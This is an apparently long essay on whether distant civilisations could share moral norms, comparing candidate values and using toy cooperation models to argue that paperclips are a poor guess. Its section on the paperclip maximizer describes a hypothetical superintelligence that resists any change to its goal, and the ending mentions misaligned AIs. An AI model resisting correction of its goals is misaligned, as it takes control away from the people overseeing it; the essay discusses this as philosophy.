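Almost any creature that can suffer wants its suffering to stop, and it needs no theory to want this. The case for healing is also simple, since a civilisation can keep relying on members who recover. Beings that cared about working order but not about feelings might still call healing good.

It is harder to get from "my suffering is bad" to "suffering is bad wherever it occurs", and only the wider judgement gives anyone a reason to help strangers. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee that step, because agents can reason well about cooperation and still have terrible values, as a thought experiment of Oesterheld's shows. In his donation game, adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, each of 20 players can either add $2 to everyone else's winnings or add $5 to their own. If they all reason alike and cooperate, each ends up with $38. If they all defect, each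 gets $5. Oesterheld then replaces the players with pure sadists and the money with hours in which to torture someone. The case for cooperating is just as strong, since at the same rates each sadist gets 38 hours instead of 5.

Civilisations that cared about everyone's welfare might still disagree about whether to put preventing agony first or to create as many happy lives as possible. The two groups would differ on whether to settle an empty planet where most people would flourish but a few would suffer horribly. Preventing extreme suffering is probably the easier aim to agree on, because those who want more happy lives generally share it, while some who hold it see no need for more lives. There may also be civilisations of capable machines that feel nothing, and they would have no obvious reason to adopt either aim.

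### Diversity and tolerance

Critch asks whether it would be good or bad for one civilisation to threaten another with lethal force to take the other's resources and use them for its own values. He is fairly sure that strangers would answer "bad", by the same reasoning as for stealing and killing, extended to civilisations. If he is right, the norms that most civilisations recognise would include limits on how strictly anyone may enforce those norms, and each civilisation would keep some freedom to explore its own idea of the good. He compares this to the balance between exploring new strategies and exploiting those known to work.

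Tolerance is a strong candidate because no civilisation can be certain that it is in the majority, so each has a good reason to want minorities left alone. But tolerance can conflict with the other candidates. If one planet tortures its prisoners and another could stop it, tolerance counts against interfering and concern about suffering counts in favour. Critch says that local freedom deserves support "to some extent", but nobody has worked out how much.

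Valuing diversity goes further than tolerance, because it means being glad of a neighbour's odd customs rather than just putting up with them. The case for it is weaker, since there are short arguments for sameness too. Shared measurements and a common rule of the road, for example, make life easier. It is also unclear what counts as diverse. If a library held a million copies of one novel, each with a different misprint, every book would be different, but the collection might not count as diverse. One reader of Critch's essay proposed openness to novelty as a focal norm, arguing that a closed civilisation can't adapt. The same reader noted that openness doesn't show up consistently as a personality trait across human cultures, and suspected that some norms become available only to civilisations with enough technology and organisation.

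### Mercy to the powerless

Another reader of the essay suggested that strangers would call it *good* to exclude beings with no effective power from moral consideration and exploit them to any degree. Critch disagreed. He thinks sentient beings would generally like some kind of cosmic insurance in case they lose their own power one day. They would therefore want a norm against merciless exploitation strongly enough to say so and to expect most others to say so. He is "pretty sure" of this, though less confident than he is of his verdict on stealing.

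We can put a price on the insurance. Let p be the chance that a civilisation will one day be at others' mercy, L its loss if they exploit it, and c what it gives up by sparing the weak while it is strong. The insurance is worth buying if

p × L > (1 − p) × c.

If L is a hundred times c, p only has to be above 1/101, or about 1%. But unlike someone who buys insurance, a strong civilisation that shows mercy is owed nothing if its luck turns. And p falls as a civilisation becomes more secure, so those with the most power to show mercy have the least to gain from it as insurance.

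The other reader made a version of this point. He said that nobody powerful is coming to make humans behave better, and that the cosmos probably contains many beings who have neither power nor defenders. Critch answered that a norm can be focal even if few follow it. He also thinks it reasonably likely that someone is observing Earth, perhaps in a simulation or a "vivarium" (a world built to house life), and that our descendants may meet aliens who judge us by how we treated sentient beings. The reader replied that any observers evidently don't care enough to intervene, and that the most powerful aliens we meet first will probably be more expansionist than we are. Both are guessing about the aliens. The reader's argument about the observers is stronger, because observers who never intervene offer the powerless very little.

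Raemon doubted that any norm would keep immensely powerful beings from flattening much weaker ones, and gave grass as an example. Norms make obvious sense between parties whose power is within a few orders of magnitude, especially if they can communicate or adjust to each other. Critch said that a very small moral weight is still different from none, which is true, but such a small weight rarely changes a decision. Another commenter wondered what would stop a great coalition of civilisations from treating humans as we treat oysters or our own mitochondria.

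All of this rests on the idea that the powerless have nothing to offer. Oesterheld's account of cooperation weakens this objection but does not remove it. On his account, a strong civilisation can have reason to help a weak one that will never repay it, as long as the weak one takes part in the same kind of reasoning. Beings that don't take part, such as cows, are left out because the participants lose nothing by excluding them, unless enough participants happen to care about them.

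### What distant cooperators might value

Oesterheld's paper also lists five conditions for taking part in the exchange. An agent must care about states of the world, not only its own actions or state of mind. It must care about places it will never reach. Others must be able to work out its values and have some power to promote them. The exchange must leave everyone better off than without it.

His example is someone who wants only to reduce suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can either add 1 unit to her own cause or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which adds 100 units to what distant cooperators value. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and miserable creatures, and faces much the same choice in reverse. If the two reason alike, each gets more of what they value by helping the other.

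How alike do they have to be? Suppose I can keep a benefit k or give another agent a benefit b, and it has the same choice about me. Write P(C|C) for the chance that it cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) for the chance that it cooperates if I defect. Cooperating is better for me when

b > k / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If we have an 80% chance of choosing alike, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gift must be worth more to the recipient than five-thirds of what the giver gives up. If the chance is only 51%, the gift must be worth more than fifty times what the giver gives up. Weak similarity therefore rules out all favours except those where the giver gives up very little relative to the benefit.

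Oesterheld doesn't expect good reasoners to end up with the same values, because decision theory can serve any goal. He looks for evidence about their values in human values, especially those of people who accept this kind of cooperation, and in the processes that shape values, such as biological and cultural evolution and the transition to advanced AI. He suggests starting from human attitudes and checking whether those processes systematically favour them, which would help separate accidental attitudes from those that arise widely. He warns that the human sample is small, that most cooperators may be AIs, and that it is easy to invent stories about why a human custom must be universal.

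Oesterheld distinguishes near values, about things close to us, from far values, about distant things. For example, many people who favour legalising cannabis would still be uncomfortable if their daughter began smoking it regularly. Distant cooperators have no stake in each other's near values, so only far values are relevant to cooperation between them. He draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about distant events than about nearby ones. He expects it to apply to many other intelligent species, because planning ahead and making tools require abstract thought. If so, the values that matter among distant civilisations will tend to be general ones, like fairness, rather than rules for family life. But people's attitudes towards distant things also tend to be weaker, so agents may share far values without being willing to give up much for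 them.

Anyone who tries to improve on other beings' stated values may also be tempted to do what he calls "superrationalizing". A mother might reason that everyone would put her son first if they had spent as much time with him as she has. A philosopher who concludes that all enlightened aliens would share her ethics may be doing the same thing.

Oesterheld claims only weak evidence about what distant cooperators value, so his practical advice is general and includes promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. His kind of cooperation, unlike Critch's, doesn't strictly need consensus values. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, under ideal conditions each participant would follow the same compromise function, which reflects how values are distributed among all the cooperators. A value that only a few of them held would still get some weight.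 In practice we have no way of discovering the unusual values, and a civilisation can serve only the values it can guess, which are mostly the widely shared ones.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom works from the top down, starting with the "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. The universe may be infinite and contain advanced civilisations, we may live in a simulation, there may be a god, or humans may build superintelligences that later become part of a host. The host might influence places it can't reach, if their inhabitants care about what happens in the places it controls and expect it to take their conduct into account.

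He guesses at the character of a "good cosmic citizen" but doesn't say what the host's norms are. Such a citizen would be modest, lawful and cooperative, and would contribute to the whole without pressing its own claims too hard. He compares it to a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. She may have a moral reason to go along with them, even if she is strong enough to shut it. He also suspects that the host would care more about how cooperative a new AI system was than about which goals it had. Goals that are easy to satisfy would help, because beings that have them are easy to strike a deal with. Humans, for example, would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

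These are sensible guesses, but they are about how a newcomer should treat the host's norms and don't identify what the norms are. A visitor who resolves to obey the local law still has to find out which side of the road to drive on. Whether deference is good also depends on the host. Bostrom allows that its members might be in conflict or pursue unrelated aims, and if the host were made up of Oesterheld's sadists, a deferential newcomer would follow their norms.

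How such norms might form makes a difference to what they could contain. A commentary on Bostrom's paper from 2026 separates three routes:

- Through contact, norms could grow up much as they do on Earth, between neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly. Each side can check what happens at the border but not what happens deep inside the other's territory, so these norms would mostly cover conduct at the border.
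- Through bargaining over influence, civilisations could settle policies in advance, because messages take too long for haggling. A much stronger party might simply dictate terms. The commentary calls that domination and doesn't count the result as a norm.
- Through acausal coordination, civilisations that can't communicate could each model how the others decide and choose a policy accordingly. This depends on their reasoning in similar ways, and the commentary considers it the most speculative route.

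Respect for boundaries fits the first two routes well, since neighbours and negotiators both need to know where one party's control ends. Mercy fits the second badly, because the powerless take no part in negotiations. But civilisations that never meet have only the third route and any habits they carry over from dealing with their own neighbours. So a norm that is almost inevitable between neighbours might be much less common between strangers.

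### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements made for this comparison and do not come from the works discussed here. Each rating applies to the form of the value that its common cause is most likely to produce. For example, evolution may make creatures hate their own pain, but that alone wouldn't make them care about pain in another galaxy, so well-being gets only "partly" for agent-neutrality. Boundaries get the same rating because most beings care first about their own boundaries.

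| Candidate | Short description | Independent of biology | Common cause | Short argument over its opposite | Scale-invariant | Agent-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and consent | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but scales can conflict | Partly |
| Survival and resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if valued as an end |
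| Well-being and less suffering | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tolerance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Diversity as an end | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mercy to the powerless | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

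## Why would paperclips be a poor choice?

Paperclips entered the subject as an example of a goal that no sensible person would choose, and nobody seriously proposes them as a value that civilisations share. In March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mentioned on a mailing list an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Later that year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody has settled which of the two writers thought of the example first.

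Bostrom used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate his worry that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake when they design an AI's goals. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, Yudkowsky later said that he had meant something else. In his version, the programmers give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The entry also says that paperclips suited the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips seem harmless and stir no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

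Both versions rely on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, because a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

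The thesis is about which goals are possible. It doesn't show that paperclips are a good guess at what strangers value, because that depends on which goals are common or predictable. If anything, the more goals a mind could have, the less likely a stranger is to have the one you picked. Bostrom suggests that we can still make some predictions about an AI from what its designers wanted, from any human mind it was copied from, and from what is useful for almost every goal. He also expects evolved aliens to care about such things as food, injury and offspring. None of this gives us a reason to expect a paperclip goal unless somebody happens to build one in.

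### What counts against paperclips

Paperclips would be a poor choice because nothing would lead many civilisations to value them in particular. They do meet two of the six criteria for a consensus value. They have a short description, at least in human languages, and they are agent-neutral, since a paperclip maximiser would value a paperclip in any galaxy. They are more agent-neutral than survival, which each civilisation wants mainly for itself.

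Paperclips are a poor choice partly because many other objects are just as simple, including staples, hairpins, drawing pins and others that humans have never named. If a wire has four bends, and each bend can have any of ten angles, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible shapes, even before counting different metals and sizes. One of these shapes looks special to us because it holds sheets of paper together.

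A civilisation that never used paper would have no reason to single out the shape of a paperclip. Humans wrote for thousands of years without paper, and minds that live in computers would have no sheets to clip together. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch requires the concepts in a cosmic question to be general enough to mean something to a very wide audience. Paperclips fail this test unless we describe them as bent wire, and then it is unclear which bends matter. Even two civilisations that both prize paperclips might want different things and think each other's output worthless. The one in Critch's example wants beautiful paperclips, while a squiggle maximiser wants each squiggle to be as small as possible so that it can make more of them.

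Scarcity pushes civilisations towards some rule about who controls what, but no similar pressure makes them value paperclips for their own sake. An office buys thousands of them only to keep its pages in order. A civilisation might come to value them this way by accident, for example through a mistake in building an AI, but a different mistake elsewhere would probably lead to a different object. Even if misaligned AIs made up most of the population, paperclips would be a good guess only if a large share of those AIs had gone wrong in the same way.

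Paperclips also lack the kind of short argument that supports the norm against stealing. If we asked strangers whether making paperclips is good or bad, someone might say that it wastes metal, but that is an argument against waste and applies equally to staples. With nothing else to go on, the strangers would have to choose by coin toss, and any two would agree half the time.

### What a bad guess costs

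We can estimate how much is at stake with a simple model of a million civilisations, each able to make one unit of something. Each civilisation values one of 10,000 equally likely objects, such as the wire shapes, at 1 per unit, wherever the unit exists. They all also value some common good at 0.01 per unit, and they all follow the same policy.

If each civilisation makes its own object, it gets 1 from its own unit. About one in 10,000 of the other 999,999 civilisations values the same object, and they contribute about 100 more, for a total of about 101. If all of them make the common good instead, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, or about 99 times as much.

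| What everyone makes | Value to a civilisation that prizes paperclips | Value to any other civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Its own favourite object | 101 | 101 |
| Paperclips | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The common good | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Paperclips would be a poor choice because 9,999 out of 10,000 civilisations would get nothing from a universe full of them. A civilisation that loves paperclips would like everyone to make them, but every other civilisation could say the same about its own favourite.

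The common good doesn't have to be worth much for this to work. Let v be the value of one unit. Making it is better when 1,000,000 × v is more than 101, so the break-even value is 0.000101, or about 0.0001. With N civilisations and K equally likely objects, the break-even value is approximately

v = 1/N + 1/K.

When there are very many civilisations, the first term almost disappears, so the case against paperclips depends heavily on how many other things a civilisation might have prized instead. With only ten objects rather than 10,000, the common good would have to be worth about 0.1 per unit to win, so it would lose at 0.01.

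Tastes are independent in this model, so a paperclip lover can't treat her own taste as evidence that others share it. It only adds one person, herself, to the number of admirers she would otherwise have expected. If some unknown cause made certain objects popular everywhere, her taste would be some evidence about which ones. But a staple lover could reason the same way about staples, so this reasoning wouldn't lead them to choose the same object.

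The model also assumes that everyone follows the same policy, and the case for cooperating depends heavily on this. If a civilisation's choice had no bearing on the others and they were all going to make the common good, it would get 10,000.99 by making its own object and only 10,000 by joining them. The calculation changes if its choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose that its choosing the common good raises the probability that each of the others does so by r. The civilisation gives up 0.99 on its own unit and can expect to gain about 9,900 × r from the rest, so cooperating is better if r is above about 0.0001. That threshold seems low, but nobody knows whether any real pair of distant civilisations would meet it.

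### Consensium

A more detailed model leads to a similar conclusion. It comes from *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a February 2026 note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the model, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares. The note calls the second option "consensium", after "hedonium", the good that would best satisfy someone who cares only about pleasure. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as consensium, and nobody cares about anyone else's simulations. If everyone makes simulations of herself, each person gets a value of 1. If everyone makes consensium, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

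Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the underlying problem to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might be willing to help relieve poverty as long as everyone else did too. Poverty relief is an example of a "moral public good", something people want to exist for moral reasons and can enjoy whether or not they paid for it.

Ordinary moral trades, in which each side adjusts its plans to suit the other, are worth much less when each side wants as much as possible of a different thing. In an example from Forethought, one person wants pleasure, another wants freedom, and each has a galaxy. Even if they found a way of life that achieved 99.999% of what each could want from both galaxies, each would get only about twice as much as without the trade. To gain a hundredfold, people would need a single good that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems.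 It is hard to imagine an object that would be nearly ideal for someone who wants paperclips, someone who wants staples and someone who wants hairpins.

A second version of the model adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. If a person spends x on basics such as food and y on simulations of herself, and everyone together spends g on consensium, her utility is

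u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

An extra dollar on basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of simulations, when she has spent $400. People who act alone therefore put the other $9,600 into simulations and nothing into consensium. If they all act together, each dollar she gives comes with about ten billion from the others, so it is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Each person then spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, which receives $99 trillion. If there were fewer than five billion people, simulations would still be worth more to each of them, and consensium would receive nothing.

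People on one planet would find this hard to arrange because each would rather let the others pay. Forethought modelled contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who each value the shared good at 1% of their private one, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a value of 0.001%, it succeeds only one time in 100,000, although each person would gain $900 for every dollar paid. Forethought concludes that taxes are the most promising method. Civilisations that never meet can't tax each other, so they would have to rely on evidential cooperation. A civilisation whose choice is good evidence of what many others will do can't expect to keep its own resources while they give theirs.

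Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the agents whose choices are correlated with yours want the same things as you. Forethought expresses this as a ratio:

(correlated agents who hold the consensus value) / (correlated agents who hold the idiosyncratic value).

The gain is this ratio multiplied by the value of the consensus good relative to the idiosyncratic one. In the example with a million civilisations, the ratio is 1,000,000 to 101, or about 9,900. Multiplying it by the relative value of 0.01 gives the same 99-fold gain as before. If someone cares only about her own consumption, nobody else shares her idiosyncratic value, so the ratio could be enormous.

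But the agents whose choices are most correlated with ours may also be the ones with our tastes. A near-copy of a paperclip maximiser probably reasons like it and wants paperclips too. If the common good is worth 0.01 per unit, cooperation is worthwhile only when fewer than one in a hundred of the correlated agents prizes the same object. The note's thousand-fold figure illustrates what cooperation might achieve under certain assumptions and is not an estimate. Its authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding go together.

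### Where the gain disappears

Both models assume that value is linear, meaning the millionth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. Many people today don't seem to act as if this were true. Forethought observes that when people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. If a civilisation always spends 99% of its resources on its own projects and 1% on common goods, a better exchange rate won't change the split.

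A footnote in the Forethought note shows how a rational agent could end up with such fixed shares. Suppose one part of a person wants only private goods, another wants only common goods, and the two bargain. If they choose the split that maximises x^a × g^b, where x is her spending on private goods and g her spending on common goods, she will always divide her spending between them in the ratio a to b. But if the private part's satisfaction rises only with the logarithm of x while the other's rises in proportion to g, they will maximise g × ln x, and the share spent on common goods will grow with her wealth. She would then spend about 70% of a budget of 33 units on common goods, and about 87% of a budget of 7,900 units.

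I think fixed shares are the most serious difficulty for the consensium model, because they describe the only civilisation we can observe. Forethought replies that very rich agents will soon satisfy any wants that have diminishing returns, and will then spend the rest on their linear wants. This is plausible, but it assumes that they have linear wants, and the note expresses great uncertainty about future preferences.

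Some private wants are easily satisfied. A civilisation that wants only a thousand paperclips can make them quickly and devote the rest of its resources to the common good without any deal. Forethought points out that in such cases a single ruler may devote more to common goods than many coordinated people would, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than everyone's.

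Civilisations also gain nothing from a deal if they have no values in common, because there is no common good for them to make, or if their values are all the same.

Between these extremes, they may still not choose the value that is most widely shared. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a population of ten billion, a billion of whom belong to the same nation and feel as she does. She values her nation's benefit at 0.01 per unit and consensium at 0.0001. Working with her fellow nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, while working with everyone is worth 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million, so she chooses the nation. In general, a smaller group of size S wins her over from a larger one of size L when

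S × v_S > L × v_L,

where v_S and v_L are the values she puts on each group's good.

The same could happen among our million civilisations. Suppose 50,000 of them prefer paperclips, staples or similar items, but value any bent wire at 0.5 per unit. If they all make bent wire, each gets 25,000, which is more than the 10,000 it would get if all million made the common good. Everyone else would find the wire useless. Narrower values may therefore survive if groups of civilisations have similar ones, and a civilisation that prefers paperclips would probably do best to cooperate with those that prefer staples.

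Coordination can also serve bad ends. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as possible consensus goals, and suggests that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers too harshly. A group that shares its values may also be easier to threaten, because one threat can frighten all its members. Forethought still expects most people to benefit overall, but those who mainly want to avoid terrible outcomes might not.

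None of these difficulties makes paperclips a better guess at what strangers want. A civilisation that can't or doesn't want to cooperate with others will make whatever it values, but it would still have no reason to make paperclips for somebody else.

### Conventions with a history

An arbitrary choice can still become focal. Drivers keep to the right in France and to the left in Britain. Neither side is better, but each works where everyone uses it, and drivers don't need to work out again why it was chosen. Each country's side is a product of its history, and drivers keep to it to avoid head-on collisions. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, when the government moved them all to the right overnight.

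Paperclips have a history like this among people who study AI risk. If a hundred of them had to name the same pointless goal for a machine without conferring, "paperclips" would probably be by far the most common answer. Twenty years of articles and jokes have made it the obvious choice, although staples would have worked just as well as an example in 2003.

Conventions of this sort spread because people can see what others have done. Swedish drivers could all switch sides of the road together because they had heard the announcement. Civilisations that never meet have no shared past and no way to announce anything to each other. As with the unlabelled discs, they can't break a tie using something that only one of them knows.

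Chance alone would give some object a small lead. If 10,000 objects have an average of 100 admirers each, the most popular will have about 140. If every civilisation could see the full tally, they might all settle on that object. But a civilisation that can see only its own preference doesn't know which object is ahead.

Strangers could still agree on general rules about conventions. Any society with fast vehicles on narrow roads can work out that drivers should all keep to the same side, even though it can't work out which side another planet uses. A short argument supports the general rule but not the particular choice. If paperclips have any place among consensus values, it may be under a similarly general rule, that a civilisation should be free to make the harmless things it loves. Strangers might agree on that without knowing what those things are.

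### Making what you make best

*Universes can specialize*, an essay on acausal cooperation, gives a reason why we might make paperclips even if we don't care about them. It argues that each universe should produce whatever it has a comparative advantage in, meaning whatever it can make most efficiently relative to the alternatives. The argument covers universes that may differ completely from ours, including some that aren't made of atoms. A universe that was good at making "diamonds" would fill itself with diamonds for those elsewhere who love them, and its own inhabitants would get what they want from universes that can make it more efficiently.

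Suppose our universe can turn a unit of resources into ten paperclips or one happy life, while another can turn it into one paperclip or ten happy lives. We care about happy lives, and they care about paperclips. If each side makes what it wants, we get one happy life and they get one paperclip. If each makes what the other wants, we get ten happy lives and they get ten paperclips. This works like ordinary trade, except that no goods move between the universes.

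This argument is sound when productivity differs greatly. In our population of a million, a unit of paperclips is worth 1 to each of about 100 civilisations, or 100 in total, while a unit of the common good is worth 0.01 to each of a million, or 10,000 in total. If we simply add up everyone's benefits, a universe should make paperclips only if it is more than 100 times as good at making them as at making the common good. Productivity might differ that much between universes with different physics, but this is less likely among civilisations in a single universe, which have the same elements and physical laws.

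It is also much harder to find civilisations that want paperclips than to guess a value that many civilisations share. *Universes can specialize* suggests simulating other universes to find out what their inhabitants want, a computationally demanding step that Critch hoped to avoid. If one civilisation in 10,000 loves paperclips, we would have to examine about 10,000 civilisations to expect to find one that does.

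Rare customers may not pay well either. In the essay, someone called Alice badly wants a particular QR code somewhere in your universe. You couldn't charge her much, because your neighbours could make it too, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making it. Some beings might similarly want one small object in every universe, which would justify making a single paperclip but not turning a galaxy into paperclips.

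One commenter objected to the whole scheme, arguing that what other universes produce is already fixed from our point of view, so we only lose by giving up what we want. The essay's author compared the case to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. If other civilisations predict us that well, our decision settles both what we do and what they have foreseen. The reply works if such predictors exist, but predicting beings in a universe with different physics may be far harder than predicting a neighbour.

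The author is also cautious about the market comparison, because civilisations might all pursue one compromise utility function instead of trading, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. The author doubts that there is much room for compromise between rigid aims such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness. But Emery Cooper, an expert quoted in *Universes can specialize*, expects compromise goods to matter a great deal, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Both could be right, since paperclips and staples have little to do with complex minds.

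### Merging everyone's values

Wei Dai's suggestion that civilisations merge their utility functions would lead straight to such a compromise. How a member could exploit the merger, as Critch feared, depends on which of two standard methods the parties use. The first, which follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, adds the functions together after giving each a weight:

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n.

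The other is the product from Nash's bargaining solution, where d is a party's fallback:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u_n − d_n).

Suppose A loves paperclips, B loves staples, and they have 100 tonnes of steel to divide. If they maximise the sum of their utilities with equal weights, every division scores 100, and any change in the weights gives all the steel to one side. If they instead maximise the product of their utilities, and each would get zero utility without a deal, they maximise x × (100 − x), where x is A's share in tonnes, and get 50 tonnes each.

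If A multiplies its whole function by 1,000, its preferences stay the same, but a sum with fixed weights will give it all the steel. The product is still largest at 50 tonnes each, because multiplying every possible score by the same number doesn't change which is highest. Critch calls a party that exaggerates like this a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a being that gets far more out of every resource than anyone else does.

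In the population of a million, an honest merger wouldn't make paperclips by either method. All civilisations are in the same position, and each gets far more from the common good. But suppose the 100 or so paperclip lovers, about one member in 10,000, multiply their functions by 1,000. In a simple sum, a unit of paperclips now adds 100,000 and a unit of the common good adds about 11,000, so the merged civilisation would turn everything into paperclips.

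Multiplying has a different weakness. If A splits in two and both halves join the bargain, the parties maximise x × x × (100 − x), and A's side gets two-thirds of the steel. So the parties have to decide who counts as separate before they can merge. Critch cites Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that adding utilities is like having no boundary between the parties, while multiplying them is like having one. This supports Critch's view that civilisations need norms about boundaries before they can merge their values. One reader thought merging might look much like free trade, and another pointed out that without further information a weighted sum is the only option. That still leaves n parties with n − 1 weights to argue over.

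Critch adds that a merger has to survive attempts to overthrow it, since some members might do better by joining forces against it. This could happen with the 50,000 civilisations that like any bent wire. In an equal-weighted sum, a unit of wire adds 50,000 × 0.5 = 25,000, compared with 10,000 for the common good, so the merged civilisation makes only wire. The other 950,000 get nothing, but they could get 9,500 each by leaving and making the common good themselves. Maximising the Nash product instead, with a fallback of zero for everyone, puts about 97% of resources into the common good and 3% into wire. The wire lovers then get 25,000 each, as much as they could produce for themselves, and the others get about 9,700.

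## Whose values are counted, and does it change the answer?

The paperclip calculations counted each civilisation once, whatever its size, but other ways of counting are just as legitimate. About half of all countries have fewer than ten million people, but more than a third of all people live in India or China, so the typical person lives in a country much larger than the typical one. "Most civilisations" is similarly ambiguous until we specify a reference population, which is the set of beings whose answers count and the weight each gets.

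An infinite universe makes it harder to say what share of civilisations hold a value. Bostrom points out that such a universe would contain infinitely many civilisations. Suppose infinitely many of them value knowledge and infinitely many others value growth. If we list the two kinds alternately, about half of any long stretch of the list values knowledge. If we list two growth civilisations for every knowledge civilisation, only about a third does. Both lists include every civilisation, so we can't say which share is correct without a further rule, such as counting outwards from Earth.

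In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch describes the population of civilisations he considers as "cosmically general" but doesn't fix how much each one counts. His argument about stealing weights civilisations by their number of inhabitants, and he says elsewhere that very large civilisations have a disproportionate effect on the answer. One of his reasons for caring about large civilisations is that, other things being equal, we are more likely to meet a large one than a small one. This reason makes sense for someone preparing for a meeting, but it has little bearing on civilisations that will never meet.

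The Parisian reader who chose the square in front of Notre-Dame put the question to the AI model Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and the square when he asked in French. He wondered how a method that depends so much on who takes part could give a reliable result about morality. Critch replied that people belong to several populations at once, and that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing those populations' different answers. That seems right, but it means the cosmic answer is one of several to be balanced.

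### Five ways to count twenty civilisations

Bostrom lists eight possible voting schemes for the cosmos. They include one vote per person, per country, per civilisation, per joule of free energy and per computing operation, as well as extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He warns against picking the scheme we like best and insisting on it.

A small invented population shows how much the scheme can matter. It has twenty civilisations of four kinds. The last column gives the increase in each civilisation's chance of cooperating if we cooperate.

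| What they value | Civilisations | Beings (billions) | Stars they control | Chance that each cooperates | Increase if we cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9 | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Happiness | 4 | 600 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Consent | 6 | 80 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Growth | 1 | A single mind | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Knowledge leads if we count civilisations, with nine out of twenty. Happiness leads if we count beings, and growth leads if we count stars. If we weight by readiness to cooperate, multiplying the number of civilisations by the chance that each cooperates, consent leads with 5.4, followed by knowledge with 1.8 and happiness with 1.2. If we weight by correlation with our own decision, multiplying by the last column instead, happiness leads with 2.0, followed by knowledge with 0.9 and consent with 0.3.

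A civilisation's readiness to cooperate is easy to confuse with the correlation between its choice and ours. The consent civilisations cooperate nine times in ten, but almost regardless of what we choose, so our choice gains us little from them. The happiness civilisations cooperate less often overall, but their choices follow ours closely.

Someone who hopes to gain from evidential cooperation also has to consider how much the other civilisations can produce. Multiplying each civilisation's stars by its correlation with us gives happiness a score of 20, consent 2.5 and knowledge 1. But if the growth civilisation's choice had even a 3% correlation with ours, growth would have the highest score, at 27. A civilisation with enough stars can therefore dominate the result even if it barely resembles us.

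The figures in the correlation column also apply only to us. A civilisation that reasons more like the knowledge seekers would have different figures and might decide to promote knowledge. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* concluded from evidential cooperation that there is a single best compromise morality, which follows only if all the participants use the same weights.

The same commenter suggested counting everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them, so that would-be exploiters exclude themselves. But willingness to cooperate may go together with particular values, and the commenter noted that this could rule out some moral norms. In the invented population, nobody who values growth would be left, so agreement among the remaining civilisations would partly reflect whom the rule excluded.

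Weights can even reverse Critch's favourite verdict, that stealing is bad. Suppose the growth civilisation would say that stealing is good and the other nineteen would say it is bad. "Bad" gets 95% of the vote if we count civilisations, but 10% if we count stars. If respondents to a Schelling question knew that votes were weighted by stars, the nineteen would have to guess the growth civilisation's answer.

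### If most participants are misaligned AIs

In reply to Critch's 2023 essay, Wei Dai suggested that most of the acausal economy might consist of misaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. He thinks humanity faces a very high risk from AI and sees no reason to believe that we are unusual among civilisations at this stage. He concluded that this made it even harder to work out what such an economy would look like. Critch's reply dealt with Dai's other question, about merging utility functions.

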